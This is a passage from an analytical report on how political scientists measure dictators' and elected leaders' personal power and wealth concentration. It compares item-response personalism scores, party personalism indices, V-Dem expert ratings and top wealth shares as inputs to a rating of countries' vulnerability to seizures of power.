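where θ is the leader's personalism in that year, which nobody can observe directly. The threshold, b, is the level of personalism at which yes and no are equally likely. The weight, a, is how sharply the probability rises around that level, which statisticians call discrimination.

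For an indicator with a = 2 and b = 0.5, a leader with θ = 1 has an exponent of −2 × 0.5 = −1, and the probability of a yes is 0.73. A leader with θ = 0 has an exponent of +1, and the probability is 0.27, so the answer helps considerably to tell the two leaders apart. If a were 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the answer would help very little. Kaire's model has the same form, with his β equal to a × b, but here the threshold and weight are the same for every regime, so his criticism of standard models applies.

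The researchers know the answers but not θ, so they estimate the θ that best fits each year's answers, together with the a and b that best fit all the years. They then rescale the θ estimates to run from 0 to 1. The average across all dictatorships is about 0.37.

How often dictators make each move gives a rough idea of which indicators have high thresholds. Loyalty appointments in the army and civilian office are common from a leader's first year, so they distinguish mainly among leaders with little personal power. Purges and paramilitary forces are rarer at first and become more common the longer a leader stays in power. New parties are also fairly rare. The 28 dictators who founded a party after making loyalty appointments had an average personalism score of 0.61, far above the overall mean.

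It is harder to judge which indicators discriminate best. Dictators whose first civilian move was to demand loyalty in office averaged 0.51 over their time in power, while those who started by founding a party averaged 0.31. Several military rulers, including Park Chung-hee in South Korea, founded parties to gain civilian support, and the founder does not always control such a party. Purges alone are also a poor sign of personal power, since the seven dictators who began with only purges averaged 0.19. These comparisons suggest that loyalty in office is the more informative indicator, but they are not the model's weights. The same indicators go into the averages, and leaders who demanded loyalty in office often took control of parts of the army at the same time.

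Under this formula, two leaders with no missing answers get the same score if the sum of a over their yes answers is the same, regardless of which answers were yes. This is because, in the product of the probabilities of a leader's eight answers, the answers and θ appear together only in the term exp(θ × that sum). Thresholds affect how the sum converts into a score, but not the order in which leaders rank.

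If each security indicator had a weight of 2 and each civilian one a weight of 1.5, a leader with a yes on three security indicators and a leader with a yes on all four civilian ones would both have a sum of 6, and so the same score. Yet the first could probably order troops into parliament, and the second might not be able to. This is the problem of adding up different resources again, and a more sophisticated model does not remove it, because the score still leaves out information contained in the eight separate answers.

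### Movement within one regime

The advantage of a yearly score over a fixed regime type is clearest in long regimes. Mao put loyal officers in place soon after 1949 but, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's dating, took another 15 years to gain personal control of the security forces. During the Cultural Revolution, his supporters imprisoned marshals who had helped to win the civil war. After he died in 1976, the party leadership recovered much of its influence. The regime's fixed type is the same in 1955, 1970 and 1985, whereas its yearly score can rise and fall with these changes.

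In Ethiopia, a committee of soldiers known as the Derg overthrew the emperor in 1974. Mengistu Haile Mariam was a leading member, but his rivals could still outvote or remove him. In February 1977 he had the committee's chairman and several other members killed, and later that year he had his deputy executed. In 1984 he founded the Workers' Party of Ethiopia and became its general secretary. Killing officers without a fair trial and founding a party both correspond to indicators, so the score rises even though the same regime stayed in power. An analyst with only one label for the whole period could not distinguish 1975, when a plot needed the committee's agreement, from 1985, when it mostly needed Mengistu's agreement.

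The political scientist Jessica Weeks had earlier built a simpler index, the proportion of yes answers to Geddes's original yes-or-no questions. Many of those questions concern lasting features of a regime, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda note that the index changes very little while one leader is in office. It is therefore less useful for following a rise like Mengistu's.

### The order in which dictators take control

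Escribà-Folch and Timoneda examined the eight answers separately to find out what dictators do first. Of the 466 dictators in their sample, 231 never made any of the four civilian moves, but only 113 made no move to control the security forces. Control over the security forces also tends to rise earlier and further than control over civilian institutions, although both usually grow together for the first 20 years.

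A dictator's usual first step toward personal rule is to appoint loyal people. In civilian politics, 166 dictators began by appointing loyalists to office, 83 percent of them in their first year. In the security forces, 139 began with loyalty-based promotions alone, 84 percent of them in their first year. Another 46 combined these promotions with personal control of the security apparatus, 43 combined them with purges, and 42 began with personal control alone.

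Dictators tend to purge later than is commonly thought. The seven who started with a purge and nothing else lasted less than four years on average. Another 29 purged as a second step, about six years after the first, and they lasted 16 years. Late purgers would have longer careers than average even if the purge itself made no difference, because a dictator who purges in his seventh year has already survived six, while half of all dictators are gone after five. These averages therefore don't show that waiting to purge keeps a dictator in power. The 93 dictators who took none of the eight steps lasted 2.7 years on average, excluding Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union for 18 years, and Sangoulé Lamizana, who led what is now Burkina Faso for 14. Some of them may have fallen because they did not secure their position, and others may have fallen before they had time to.

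Of the 42 leaders who began with the security apparatus, about 40 percent had come to power through an election, more than by any other route. Most other first moves in the security forces were most common among leaders who had come to power by coup. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda suggest that elected leaders had a weaker hold on the army and needed protection from it. This is one of their more useful findings for a rating, because a newly elected leader who takes personal command of the police and intelligence services does so publicly, often years before he could do without the party.

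However, a first step only weakly predicts a second. Of the 139 leaders who started with military promotions, 96 (69 percent) made no further move against the security forces. Of the 166 who started by appointing loyalists to civilian office, 117 (70 percent) made no further civilian move. Some were removed before they could, and others may have had all the control they wanted. A warning issued at every loyalist appointment would therefore usually not be followed by another step, at least on the same side of government.

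The conditions that let some dictators go further are less well understood. Geddes, Wright and Frantz emphasize divisions within the group that first took power. If its members cannot act together, the leader can bargain with each of them separately, and competition among them lets him win their support with fewer concessions. This agrees with Kaire's argument that a divided elite is a weak restraint, and suggests looking at elites' cohesion before a leader has taken any of the eight steps. Opportunities also arise later. In Sierra Leone, Joseph Momoh placed loyalists in the army when he came to power in 1985, but took personal control of the security apparatus only in 1987, after uncovering a plot against him. A failed attempt to remove a leader gives him a motive and an excuse to take more power, and for a time his remaining rivals are less able to threaten him.

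### Other indices of dictators' power

*Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies* (Sumner and Gandhi 2020) starts from a similar idea, that elites who help a dictator into office can also remove him, and that he becomes safer once he escapes their control. Its index also uses an item response model, but relies more on facts that are easy to look up and require less judgment from coders, such as how many official positions the ruler holds, whether his relatives are in office, and whether he founded the party that supports him. However, the index has less information on who commands the police and the army. It also smooths each leader's scores over time, which reduces noise but can blur a sudden seizure of power. According to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, case comparisons by other researchers found that the Geddes, Wright and Frantz data follow the steady rise of many dictators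 more closely.

The political scientist Xavier Márquez combined eight existing measures into an index that covers democracies as well as dictatorships. The measures include ratings of how far courts and legislatures limit the executive, the executive's corruption, the turnover of leaders, and Geddes's regime types. One of the turnover measures is an HHI of years in office, which ranges from 0 to 1. A regime that one leader has run for ten years scores 1, and a regime that two leaders have run for five years each scores 0.5. Every regime therefore scores 1 in its first year, even if a committee is in charge. This measure has little influence on the index, because its correlation with the hidden trait that the index estimates is only 0.27 in absolute value, compared with 0.91 for the limits that courts impose. The index therefore mainly measures how weak courts and legislatures are. It could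 give a high score to a regime whose leader needs the agreement of several politburo colleagues, if judges cannot interfere with their decisions.

Computers can now do some of the coding. An online data explorer, also called *Personalism in Dictatorships*, scores 497 autocratic leaders from 123 countries on 11 indicators. It draws on constitutional texts, Wikipedia, and Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Four indicators concern institutions:

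- a constitution without term limits
- a presidency for life
- at least two relatives in government
- an oath of loyalty to the leader personally

The other seven concern signs of a personality cult, such as statues, grandiose titles and portraits on banknotes. Anyone can repeat the procedure with less work than reading histories of 118 countries would take.

The automated index has serious weaknesses, though, for judging who could seize power. No indicator covers control of the army, the police or the party executive. Each leader gets one score for his whole career, so the index cannot show him gaining control over time. It also counts a statue that admirers built after his death the same as one he commissioned. Only about 1,075 of the 2,090 leaders' terms since 1946 in its source list could be linked to Wikidata, and obscure autocrats are the most likely to be missing. If a leader is included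 but Wikidata has no relevant entry for an indicator, that indicator defaults to no. A ruler who avoids publicity can therefore look less personalist than he is, which matters because people planning to seize power are often secretive.

### How much the measures disagree

Blattman and colleagues compared six measures by using each to divide autocracies into personalist and "institutionalized" ones, in which a party, army or other body constrains the leader. They estimated whether income per person changed differently after a country moved to one type or the other. The estimates use data from 1960 to 2010 and control for fixed differences between countries, worldwide shocks, and the previous four years' income. Polity's measure in the table grades limits on the executive, V-Dem's "presidentialism" mainly measures legal limits on it, and "veto players" counts the branches of government that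 can block policy.

| Measure of personalism | Correlation with the yearly score | Estimated effect on income, in percent | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly score (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) | 1 | +0.12 | No |
| Fixed types (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) | 0.43 | −0.64 | No |
| Sumner and Gandhi | 0.13 | −0.99 | Yes |
| Polity executive constraints | 0.12 | +0.06 | No |
| V-Dem presidentialism | 0.23 | +0.23 | No |
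| Veto players | 0.17 | −0.86 | Yes |

The effect is the difference between personalist and institutionalized autocracies in the first year after a transition. Personalist rule lowers income by about 1 percent under Sumner and Gandhi's measure, but has no detectable negative effect under the yearly score. Blattman and colleagues conclude that whenever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the difference comes from the personalist ones. This is a fair reading of all six results together, but a researcher who used only one of them could have reported either a substantial loss or none.

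The low correlations are more troubling for a rating than the different results on growth, since a measure can be good without predicting growth. Different measures of whether a country is an autocracy correlate at 0.73 to 0.92, but no pair of personalism measures exceeds 0.46. Dividing countries into two groups may account for some of the disagreement. If two bell-shaped scores were each split at the median, a correlation of 0.125 between the resulting two-group measures would correspond to about 0.2 between the full scores, which is still low.

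The measures broadly agree that Augusto Pinochet's Chile was personalist. They disagree about Mao's China, and even Geddes, Wright and Frantz's own fixed types and yearly scores disagree about Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. An analyst should therefore not substitute one index for another when data run out, because holding many offices, ignoring the courts and commanding the secret police are different kinds of power. The yearly score is arguably the most relevant to a seizure of power because half of its indicators concern the military and security forces.

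Blattman and colleagues also find that personalism is largely separate from how harsh or closed an autocracy is, so a country's democracy rating cannot substitute for a measure of personalism. The Soviet Union after Stalin was a full autocracy with a fairly strong party, whereas Hugo Chávez concentrated power in himself while Venezuela still held contested elections.

### Use in a rating of vulnerability

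A high score is good evidence that few people could stop the leader, but it records power he has already taken and should not be read as a forecast. A dictator with a yes on all eight indicators has little left to seize, so he may be less likely to carry out a further self-coup than a leader halfway up the scale, who is strong enough to push his colleagues aside but has not yet done so. A rating should use the score to measure how many people must agree before the leader can act. Using it to estimate the probability that he will act, or linking it to coups or regime collapse, requires separate evidence.

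Changes in the individual answers are more useful as warnings than the total score. If a leader takes over the intelligence services this year, he may no longer need their chief's cooperation next year, even if the total score moves only slightly. The answers also show whose cooperation a leader still needs. A leader with a yes on every security indicator and a no on "party executive" may still need the party to change the constitution. But none of the eight answers covers financiers, broadcasters or the technical staff who keep communications and AI systems running.

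The restriction to autocracies is a larger problem, because elected leaders now cause most breakdowns of democracy. Peru under Fujimori has no score before he closed Congress, since it still counted as a democracy. The index therefore starts too late to help predict the event that matters most for a vulnerability rating. *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* (2021) presents a separate index for democracies from 1991 to 2020, but its scores do not extend the autocracy series.

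The data are also old. China's scores stop two years before Xi Jinping became party leader. In Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen says that personalist dictatorships have become more common, and the article lists China alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Eritrea, Venezuela and Nicaragua. The yearly scores end too early to check this for the present.

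It is unclear whether anyone has released an extension. Blattman and colleagues still used data ending in 2010 when they revised their study in January 2026. This is weak evidence that nothing newer exists, because their main income series dates from 2012 and would have imposed almost the same limit. The *political regimes of the world dataset v20* runs to 2019 and includes personalist rule, but only as a category. V-Dem's and Polity's measures cover later years, but they are poor replacements because they correlate with the yearly score at only 0.23 and 0.12, respectively.

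The safest way to get a current rating may be to answer the eight questions again. Science Norway cites V-Dem's count of 91 autocracies, which would mean 728 answers for a single year. Two coders could work independently and publish their disagreements, and in later years they would only have to look for changes. They could ask most of the same questions about elected leaders, although a prime minister who chooses his own ministers and party officials may be doing nothing unusual.

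## Personalism in democracies, from careers and expert ratings

Half of the eight questions about dictators concern the security forces. In a democracy, the answers to those would nearly always be no, so they would barely distinguish one leader from another. Elected leaders seldom create a private militia or jail officers without trial, and in most democracies soldiers and politicians work fairly independently of one another. In *Personalism in Democracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021) therefore measure a leader's control over the ruling party. They argue that elected leaders mostly have to bargain with their parties over policy and appointments, whereas few have to bargain with officers.

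*Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor, Li and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, calls this trait party personalism. A party is more personalist the more it exists to advance its leader's career and the more control the leader has over it compared with other senior members. In a gradual seizure of power, politicians who owe the leader their seats may be less able to risk voting against him than those who could have a career without him.

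### The ten items

The index covers 1991 to 2020 and combines ten items. Eight are facts about the leader's career before first becoming president or prime minister, and two are expert ratings. The weights in the table are from the 2021 report.

| Item | What it records | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Party experience | How long the leader had belonged to an established party | 2.52 |
| Party creation | Whether the leader founded the party that backed his or her election | 2.46 |
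| Local appointed office | Whether the leader had held one with the party | 1.63 |
| National appointed office | The same for posts such as cabinet minister | 1.29 |
| National elected office | The same for posts such as member of parliament | 1.05 |
| Party rating | How far experts think the party serves one person's will and priorities | 0.75 |
| Local elected office | Whether the leader had been, for example, a mayor or governor with the party | 0.74 |
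| Legitimation rating | How far experts think the government portrays the leader as extraordinary | 0.63 |
| National party post | Whether the leader had been, for example, party treasurer | 0.56 |
| Independent office | Whether the leader had ever held office without a party | 0.54 |

Founding a party raises a leader's score, and long experience in an established party lowers it. The index leaves out the legal powers of the presidency, the electoral system, the leader's time in office, and how the leader treats courts, journalists and opponents.

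The weights work as they do in the item response model for dictators. For a yes-or-no item, one extra point of personalism multiplies the odds of a yes by exp(weight), which is about 11.7 for party creation but only 1.7 for independent office. If 20 percent of leaders at some level of personalism founded their party (odds of 1 to 4), the share one point higher would be about 75 percent (odds of 11.7 to 4). If 20 percent had held office as independents, the share one point higher would be only 30 percent. The weights of the two expert ratings are not directly comparable with the others, because the model treats ratings as continuous and their weights do not represent changes in odds.

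Each item also has a difficulty, which should show how personalist a leader typically is when the answer is yes. The report's equation adds the difficulty to the weighted personalism score, so a higher difficulty would make a yes more common. With this equation, the difficulty of 3.92 for independent office implies that 98 percent of leaders with average personalism had once held office as independents. The report's text instead associates high difficulties with high personalism, which would make sense if the equation had a minus sign. The text also gives the difficulty as 4.54, while the table has 3.92. The odds in the example don't depend on the difficulty, but probabilities calculated from these figures would be unreliable.

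### Why the leader's past makes a better warning

An index of personalism that counted attacks on journalists and judges would rise as soon as a president began a self-coup, and so would appear to predict it. In an interview with Kempf (2026), *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat*, Frantz argues that measures of populism have this problem. She says, for example, that experts became more likely to classify Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as a populist as he did more to harm democracy.

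Using a leader's career before taking office avoids this problem, because nothing a president does in office can change whether he founded his party. An analyst can answer the eight career questions the day after an election, before the winner can misuse power. The answers can therefore serve as a leading indicator of attempts to undermine democracy, though their early availability doesn't show how well they predict such attempts.

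A leader's earlier career may predict what follows without causing it. Frantz tells Kempf that Salvadorans had tired of two parties that had alternated in power since 1994, while crime made daily life dangerous. This left room for Nayib Bukele, who founded his own party, Nuevas Ideas. A crisis like that may both bring outsiders to power and make voters more tolerant of a leader who removes limits on his own power. The career items could still give a useful warning in such a case, but preventing politicians from founding parties would not remove the danger.

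The two expert ratings are more vulnerable to hindsight than the eight career items. Frantz and colleagues warn that the legitimation rating may partly reflect propaganda and suggest leaving it out of some analyses. They consider the party rating safer because it concerns only relations within the party. But it comes from a dataset whose first version dates from 2020, so experts rating Hungary's ruling party for 2010 could already know what Viktor Orbán had done since. For forecasting, an index of the career items alone would be less vulnerable to hindsight, but each leader's score would then stay the same throughout their time in office.

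### Tests of the index

Frantz and colleagues re-estimated the model separately for different groups, including presidential and parliamentary systems, rich and poor countries, and new and old democracies. The resulting scores all correlated with the original ones at 0.95 or higher, as did the scores from ten versions that each left out one item. The test of leaving out an item is fairly easy to pass because the items overlap. A politician who founds a party just before an election also has little experience in an established one, so dropping either item loses little information. Both tests show that the index is consistent, but not that leaders with high scores control their parties.

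The report examines Venezuela, which it treats as a democracy until 2005. The scores are averages over each president's time in office, and zero is roughly the average for all leaders.

| President | In office | Personalism score | Founded his party | Party rating | Legitimation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Andrés Pérez | 1989–1993 | −1.34 | No | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| Ramón José Velásquez | 1993–1994 | −1.02 | No | −1.3 | −1.6 |
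| Rafael Caldera | 1994–1999 | 1.30 | Yes | 2.1 | −1.7 |
| Hugo Chávez | 1999–2005 | 2.55 | Yes | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Pérez and Velásquez had made their careers in Democratic Action, one of the country's traditional parties. Caldera had co-founded another, COPEI, and had been president from 1969 to 1974. After falling out with COPEI, he founded National Convergence solely to support his 1993 candidacy. Chávez's Fifth Republic Movement grew out of an organization he had created in 1982.

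The order of the scores fits Venezuela's history, but this is a weak test because the researchers already knew the outcome when they chose the example. Caldera's case is more instructive. His score is well above average, but although he could have overruled his party, he did not use that freedom to stay in office. He did not run in 1998, and Chávez succeeded him.

In a similar case, Frantz tells Kempf that Emmanuel Macron's party was highly personalist but French democracy did not deteriorate. She suspects this was because he appointed many experienced people who had no reason to fear for their careers if they disagreed with him. She admits that it is hard to be sure, and an explanation found after the event needs testing elsewhere, which is easy because a new president's appointments are public. Control of the party removes one group that could refuse a leader, but others may remain. In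 Senegal, Macky Sall fully controlled his party and tried to weaken limits on the executive, but a popular movement rose against him and he lost power in 2024.

Scores on the index also change somewhat while leaders are in office. Frantz and colleagues compare each leader only with that leader's own earlier scores, and estimate that personalism rises by about 0.012 a year under leaders who founded their party. For leaders whose party chose them, the estimate is −0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The report describes the rise as 1.2 percent a year, which suggests that the index runs from 0 to 1. If so, a party founder's score would rise by about a tenth of the scale in eight years.

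The career items cannot change after the leader takes office, so all the movement comes from the two ratings, and only one of those concerns the party. A president who took full control of his party within a year would still have the same answers on the other eight items. The small figure therefore does not show that leaders gain power slowly. The party rating alone is better for following a leader in office, though it is updated only at elections.

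### From five opinions to one estimate

The legitimation rating comes from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg with more than 4,200 country experts. Typically about five experts rate a country, each working independently and choosing from a scale described in words. The scale for freedom from political killings, for example, runs from 0, where the state kills opponents systematically, to 4, where such killings do not occur. Simply averaging the answers would be misleading, because one expert may demand more than another before giving a 4.

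*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each expert perceives a country's true level with some error and then converts that perception into a category. The cutoffs between categories vary from expert to expert. Suppose two experts both perceive a country at 1.0 on the hidden scale. The first gives a 4 to anything above 0.8, while the second does so only above 1.5. They will answer 4 and 3, even though they agree about the country.

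To estimate these thresholds, V-Dem asks experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so consistently lower ratings suggest a stricter expert. Some experts also rate a second country for many years, or several others for a single year, which links the scales used in different countries. The model estimates each expert's reliability, β, and gives more weight to those who make smaller errors.

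Given the experts' perceptions and reliabilities, the estimate for a country is

(m + sum of β × perception) / (1 + sum of β)

and its variance is 1/(1 + sum of β). Here m is a starting value based on the experts' average rating, weighted by how confident they say they are. Suppose five experts perceive a country at 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, each has a reliability of 1, and m is 0.4. The estimate is 5.4/6 = 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.41. If the expert at 0.5 were completely unreliable, with a β of 0, the estimate would rise to 0.98 and the standard deviation to 0.45. With only one expert, whose β was 1, the standard deviation would be 0.71.

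The perceptions and reliabilities are also uncertain, so the model produces 1,800 plausible values for each country and period. V-Dem publishes their median and a range that contains 68 percent of them. If the ranges of two countries largely overlap, there is little basis for rating one above the other.

If no expert changes a country's rating for 50 years, the model counts those years as one observation, because the experts probably judged the whole period at once. Counting them as 50 separate agreements would make the experts look far more reliable than they are.

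However, Pemstein and colleagues largely assume that experts differ in their thresholds but do not share a bias. If all five think worse of a government because they know how it ended, they will agree closely, and the model will produce a narrow range around the wrong value. Adding more experts may not correct this hindsight bias.

### When a leader captures an established party

Frantz and colleagues recommend party creation as an easily observed warning sign, but a leader can also take over a party that others built. The career items still help if that leader is an outsider. Donald Trump did not found the Republican Party, but he had never held public office when he won the presidency in 2016, so several of the career items indicate high personalism in his case.

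They are less useful for politicians who rose within a party and came to dominate it later. Orbán had already been prime minister once by 2010, so his record of national office would make him look less personalist. Yet CNAS describes how he had taken control of the party while out of office. Only the party rating, among the ten items, measures such a change directly. Frantz faces the same difficulty with Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the long-standing leader of Brazil's Workers' Party. She tells Kempf that she does not remember how the data classify the party, but guesses that it has grown more personalist.

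The index ends in 2020, so it has no score for Trump's second term, but its authors have commented on it. In January 2024, Frantz (2024), in *Why Trump's control of the Republican Party is bad for democracy*, argued that the danger of a second term came less from Trump's ambitions than from the way power had shifted within the party. Joseph Wright gave a more detailed assessment in an interview with Gultasli, in *Prof. Wright*, before that term was a year old. He looks for three signs that a leader controls a party:

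- **Money.** Trump's daughter-in-law helped run the Republican National Committee during the 2024 campaign, and his own fund, MAGA Inc., held more than $200 million, although the constitution bars him from another term.
- **Nominations.** Legislators fear that he will back a rival in their next primary. Marjorie Taylor Greene defied him over the Epstein files and won, but then announced that she was leaving, which Wright attributes to her reluctance to face such a contest.
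- **Loyalists.** Most senior elected Republicans and nearly all executive appointees, in Wright's view, would have no political power without Trump.

Wright names John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Chief Justice John Roberts as exceptions. Both gained power before Trump entered politics and will probably keep it after he leaves, so opposing him is less risky for them.

This is one critic's judgment, made without a coding scheme that others could repeat. But researchers can check all three signs every year from campaign accounts, primary results and politicians' careers. These checks would suit a captured party better than the index's career items. *Collegial versus personal political parties* outlines three further approaches, using parties' written rules, an expert survey and coded histories of ruling-party leaders. Written rules are the easiest to check but may miss informal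 power, such as a leader's ability to fund a challenger.

The American case also raises doubts about leaving out the security forces. Wright considers their personalization the most troubling development of Trump's second term, and describes ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, as a militarized force that acts on the president's behalf. He adds that information about the security sector is poor, that local police in opposition cities have mostly not worked alongside ICE, and that the United States is nowhere near Turkey or Hungary. Frantz tells Kempf that democracies usually differ little in how leaders control the military, but that Trump's use of ICE and his efforts to purge the military partly resemble what happens in autocracies.

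A vulnerability rating should include the four security questions for elected leaders too. Yes answers will be rare and so add little to a worldwide index, but a vulnerability rating is meant to find the exceptions. A single yes would be a stronger reason for concern than a leader's short career in the ruling party.

### Scores for democracies and autocracies alike

Separate indices for democracies and dictatorships leave a gap when a country changes from one to the other. Bizzarro's preliminary draft, *Personalism and the economy*, avoids this by scoring 1,302 leaders from both kinds of regime between 1967 and 2015 on a single scale. Bizzarro defines personalism as a strategy of gaining and using power through personal resources, such as money, charisma, expertise or family ties, instead of through a party or an army.

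Bizzarro's index has three parts. The first is the leader's career, including time spent in a party and earlier elected or cabinet posts. For soldiers it uses rank, so a junior officer who seizes power counts as more personalist than a general. The second describes the organization behind the leader, including the party's age and its personalism rating from V-Party, the dataset that also supplies the party rating in Frantz and colleagues' index. The third is the share of party members and military officials in the cabinet. Bizzarro uses factor analysis, which extracts what several measures have in common, to combine the parts into a score that can run from 0 to 1.

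The median score is 0.364 for autocrats and 0.244 for elected leaders. In 2015, King Abdullah II of Jordan scores 0.863, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus 0.851, and Sweden's prime minister Stefan Löfven 0.028. Thomas Boni Yayi, a banker who won Benin's presidency as an independent, scores 0.816. He and Lukashenko both reached power without an established party, but Boni Yayi governed a democracy, where courts, opponents and voters had more chance to stop him. Deng Xiaoping scores only 0.057 in 1996 because he had spent his career in a strong party, although Escribà-Folch and Timoneda treat him as a leader who purged his rivals.

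Bizzarro's index therefore shows how leaders came to power and whom they appoint better than it shows how many people can refuse them. Unlike the career items, the cabinet data can reveal changes during a leader's time in office. But they also reintroduce some of the contamination that Frantz and colleagues tried to avoid, because replacing party ministers with personal allies may be part of a seizure of power that has already begun.

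V-Dem offers two other kinds of data for all types of regime. Its presidentialism index agrees only weakly with the yearly score for dictators, and it may miss cases where a party has stopped restraining its leader but the courts remain independent.

V-Dem's experts also judge which groups a government depends on and how large those groups are. Knutsen and colleagues used such judgments to estimate the size of regimes' supporting coalitions. These ratings help distinguish a government that relies on a few officers from one that also needs farmers or urban workers. But a democratic government also depends on many voters, so its coalition will usually look large whatever happens inside the ruling party. Two elected presidents could get the same score even if one's legislators were ready to remove him and the other's would vote for anything he proposed.

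## Wealth concentration in tax records and rich lists

Indices of personalism record careers, appointments and commands, so they miss people who hold no office but could pay for a seizure of power or for resistance to one. The usual measure of wealth concentration is the top 1 percent share, the share of a country's personal wealth owned by its richest 1 percent. Personal wealth means financial assets, housing, land and businesses, minus debts.

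### How researchers estimate top shares

Few governments keep a full register of who owns what, so researchers rely on records kept for other purposes. *Global wealth inequality on WID.world* (Bajard, Bauluz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the World Inequality Database, a leading international source, combines these records.

The estate-multiplier method estimates wealth from the estates of people who have died. If 2 percent of a country's 70-year-olds die in a year, each estate represents 50 people of that age, so one estate of €10 million adds 50 such fortunes to the estimate. But rich people tend to live longer than others their age, so each of their estates should represent more people. The income capitalization method estimates wealth from income tax returns. If shares typically pay 2 percent a year, €20,000 in dividends implies shares worth €1 million. If the owner's shares actually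 pay 4 percent, they are worth only €500,000, and the method misses shares in companies that pay no dividends.

Household surveys can cover assets that tax returns leave out, but they tend to understate what the richest own (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025, *World Inequality Report 2026*). A survey of a few thousand households is also unlikely to include a billionaire.

Rich lists fill part of this gap. Where Forbes's total for a country's billionaire wealth exceeds the database's estimate, Bajard and colleagues add the difference to the top 0.001 percent and subtract it proportionally from everyone else. Before this correction, the database estimated that the world had 3,514 billionaires with a combined $13.3 trillion in 2024, while Forbes counted 2,781 with $14.2 trillion. The totals are close partly because errors cancel out. For Europe, the uncorrected estimate was $1.0 trillion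 and Forbes's was $3.0 trillion.

Only 34 countries have suitable data, though they hold about three quarters of the world's household wealth. For the rest, Bajard and colleagues average the distributions observed elsewhere, giving more weight to countries with similar income inequality. However, a country that is a quarter of the income inequality ranking away still gets about two thirds as much weight as one with the same rank. As a result, the estimates for different countries can be very similar. The imputed top 1 percent wealth shares for Japan, Niger, Pakistan and Vietnam all fall between 24.0 and 24.7 percent.

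The table gives the most recent shares for three very different countries. The Gini coefficients calculated from these shares are slightly too low because the calculation ignores differences within each group. The last column gives the database's rating, out of 20, of each country's inequality statistics.

| Country | Bottom 50% | Middle 40% | Next 9% | Top 1% | Gini | Data quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
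| Sweden | −11.0 | 42.8 | 41.0 | 27.2 | 0.86 | 14.5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.3 | 34.7 | 34.3 | 26.7 | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| Russia | 2.9 | 22.5 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 0.79 | 4.5 |

The Emirati shares are imputed, and Russia's observed series ends in 2015. Bajard and colleagues plot Sweden among the countries with observed data but list it among those with imputed data. The near-identical top shares for Sweden and the Emirates are therefore weak evidence that the rich own similar shares of wealth in the two countries.

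### Why the Gini coefficient says little about the very top

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. To calculate it, researchers rank people from poorest to richest, plot the cumulative share of wealth against the cumulative share of the population, and subtract twice the area under the curve from 1.

Sweden has the highest Gini of the three because its poorer half has more debts than assets, not because its richest people own an unusual amount. The Gini therefore does not identify countries where a few people own most of the wealth. Despite Sweden's high Gini, *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* gives it a V-Dem liberal democracy score of 0.85 for 2024, compared with 0.06 for Russia, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether inequality helps predict democratic erosion is a separate statistical question.

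The Gini coefficient also barely changes when wealth shifts among the rich. Suppose that Russia's richest 1 percent, about 1.4 million people, each owned an equal part of their 47 percent of the country's wealth. If one of them then acquired all of it, the Gini would rise by less than 0.005, even though the number of people who have to agree on how to use that wealth would fall from 1.4 million to one. This is because changes within the top 1 percent can move the Gini by at most 0.01 times that group's share of wealth.

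The top 1 percent share would not change. A vulnerability rating should therefore use the wealth shares of much smaller groups, such as the top 0.001 percent (about 1,400 people in Russia and 110 in Sweden) or the holders of the ten largest fortunes. But the estimates for these groups are the least reliable. Bajard and colleagues find that the Forbes correction can change the top 0.001 percent share considerably, while it affects the top 1 percent share less.

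### Hidden and offshore wealth

Tax returns and surveys usually miss money held in undeclared foreign accounts or in a friend's name. Suppose the records show total wealth of 100, of which the top 1 percent own 30. If the top 1 percent also own another 10 offshore, their true share is 40 out of 110, or 36 percent.

According to WID.world, the database's website, its national accounts series include corrections for offshore wealth, but correcting a country's total does not show who owns that wealth. If researchers spread the extra 10 over the whole population in proportion to recorded wealth, the top share would stay at 30 percent.

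Rulers' own fortunes are especially hard to measure. *Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts 2023) reports that Forbes leaves politicians and royals off its rich list when their wealth cannot be separated from their power. Vladimir Putin is not on the list, despite speculation that he may be the richest person in the world. A ruler who hides his assets can therefore be missing from both the tax records and the list meant to correct them. The measured top wealth share is then too low in the countries where one person controls the most.

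### The Material Power Index

The political scientists Jeffrey Winters and Benjamin Page proposed the Material Power Index to show how much more a rich person could spend on politics than an ordinary person. It divides the average wealth of a rich group by the average wealth of the bottom 90 percent.

In Russia, the top 1 percent own 47.0 percent of the wealth, so their average wealth is 47 times the national average. The bottom 90 percent own 25.4 percent, so their average is 25.4/90, or 0.282 times the national average. The index is the ratio of these two averages, 47/0.282, or about 167. The same calculation gives 77 for Sweden and 62 for the Emirates. Shares are safer to use than the averages in *World Inequality Report 2026*, because its average for the bottom half of each country is only half of what that group's share implies.

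The index rests on the argument that wealth is itself a form of political power. The American Interest's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (2011) contrasts the "money power" of a few with the "participation power" of the many. Ordinary citizens have to give their own time and act together in large numbers, while a billionaire can pay lawyers, lobbyists and campaigners to work full time. HuffPost's *Oligarchy and Democracy in America* estimates that a handful of Americans have up to 40,000 times the "money voice" of their fellow citizens, and cites a single billionaire who kept Newt Gingrich's presidential campaign going for months in 2012. Someone planning a seizure of power can likewise use money in place of persuasion, since paid supporters don't have to believe in the cause.

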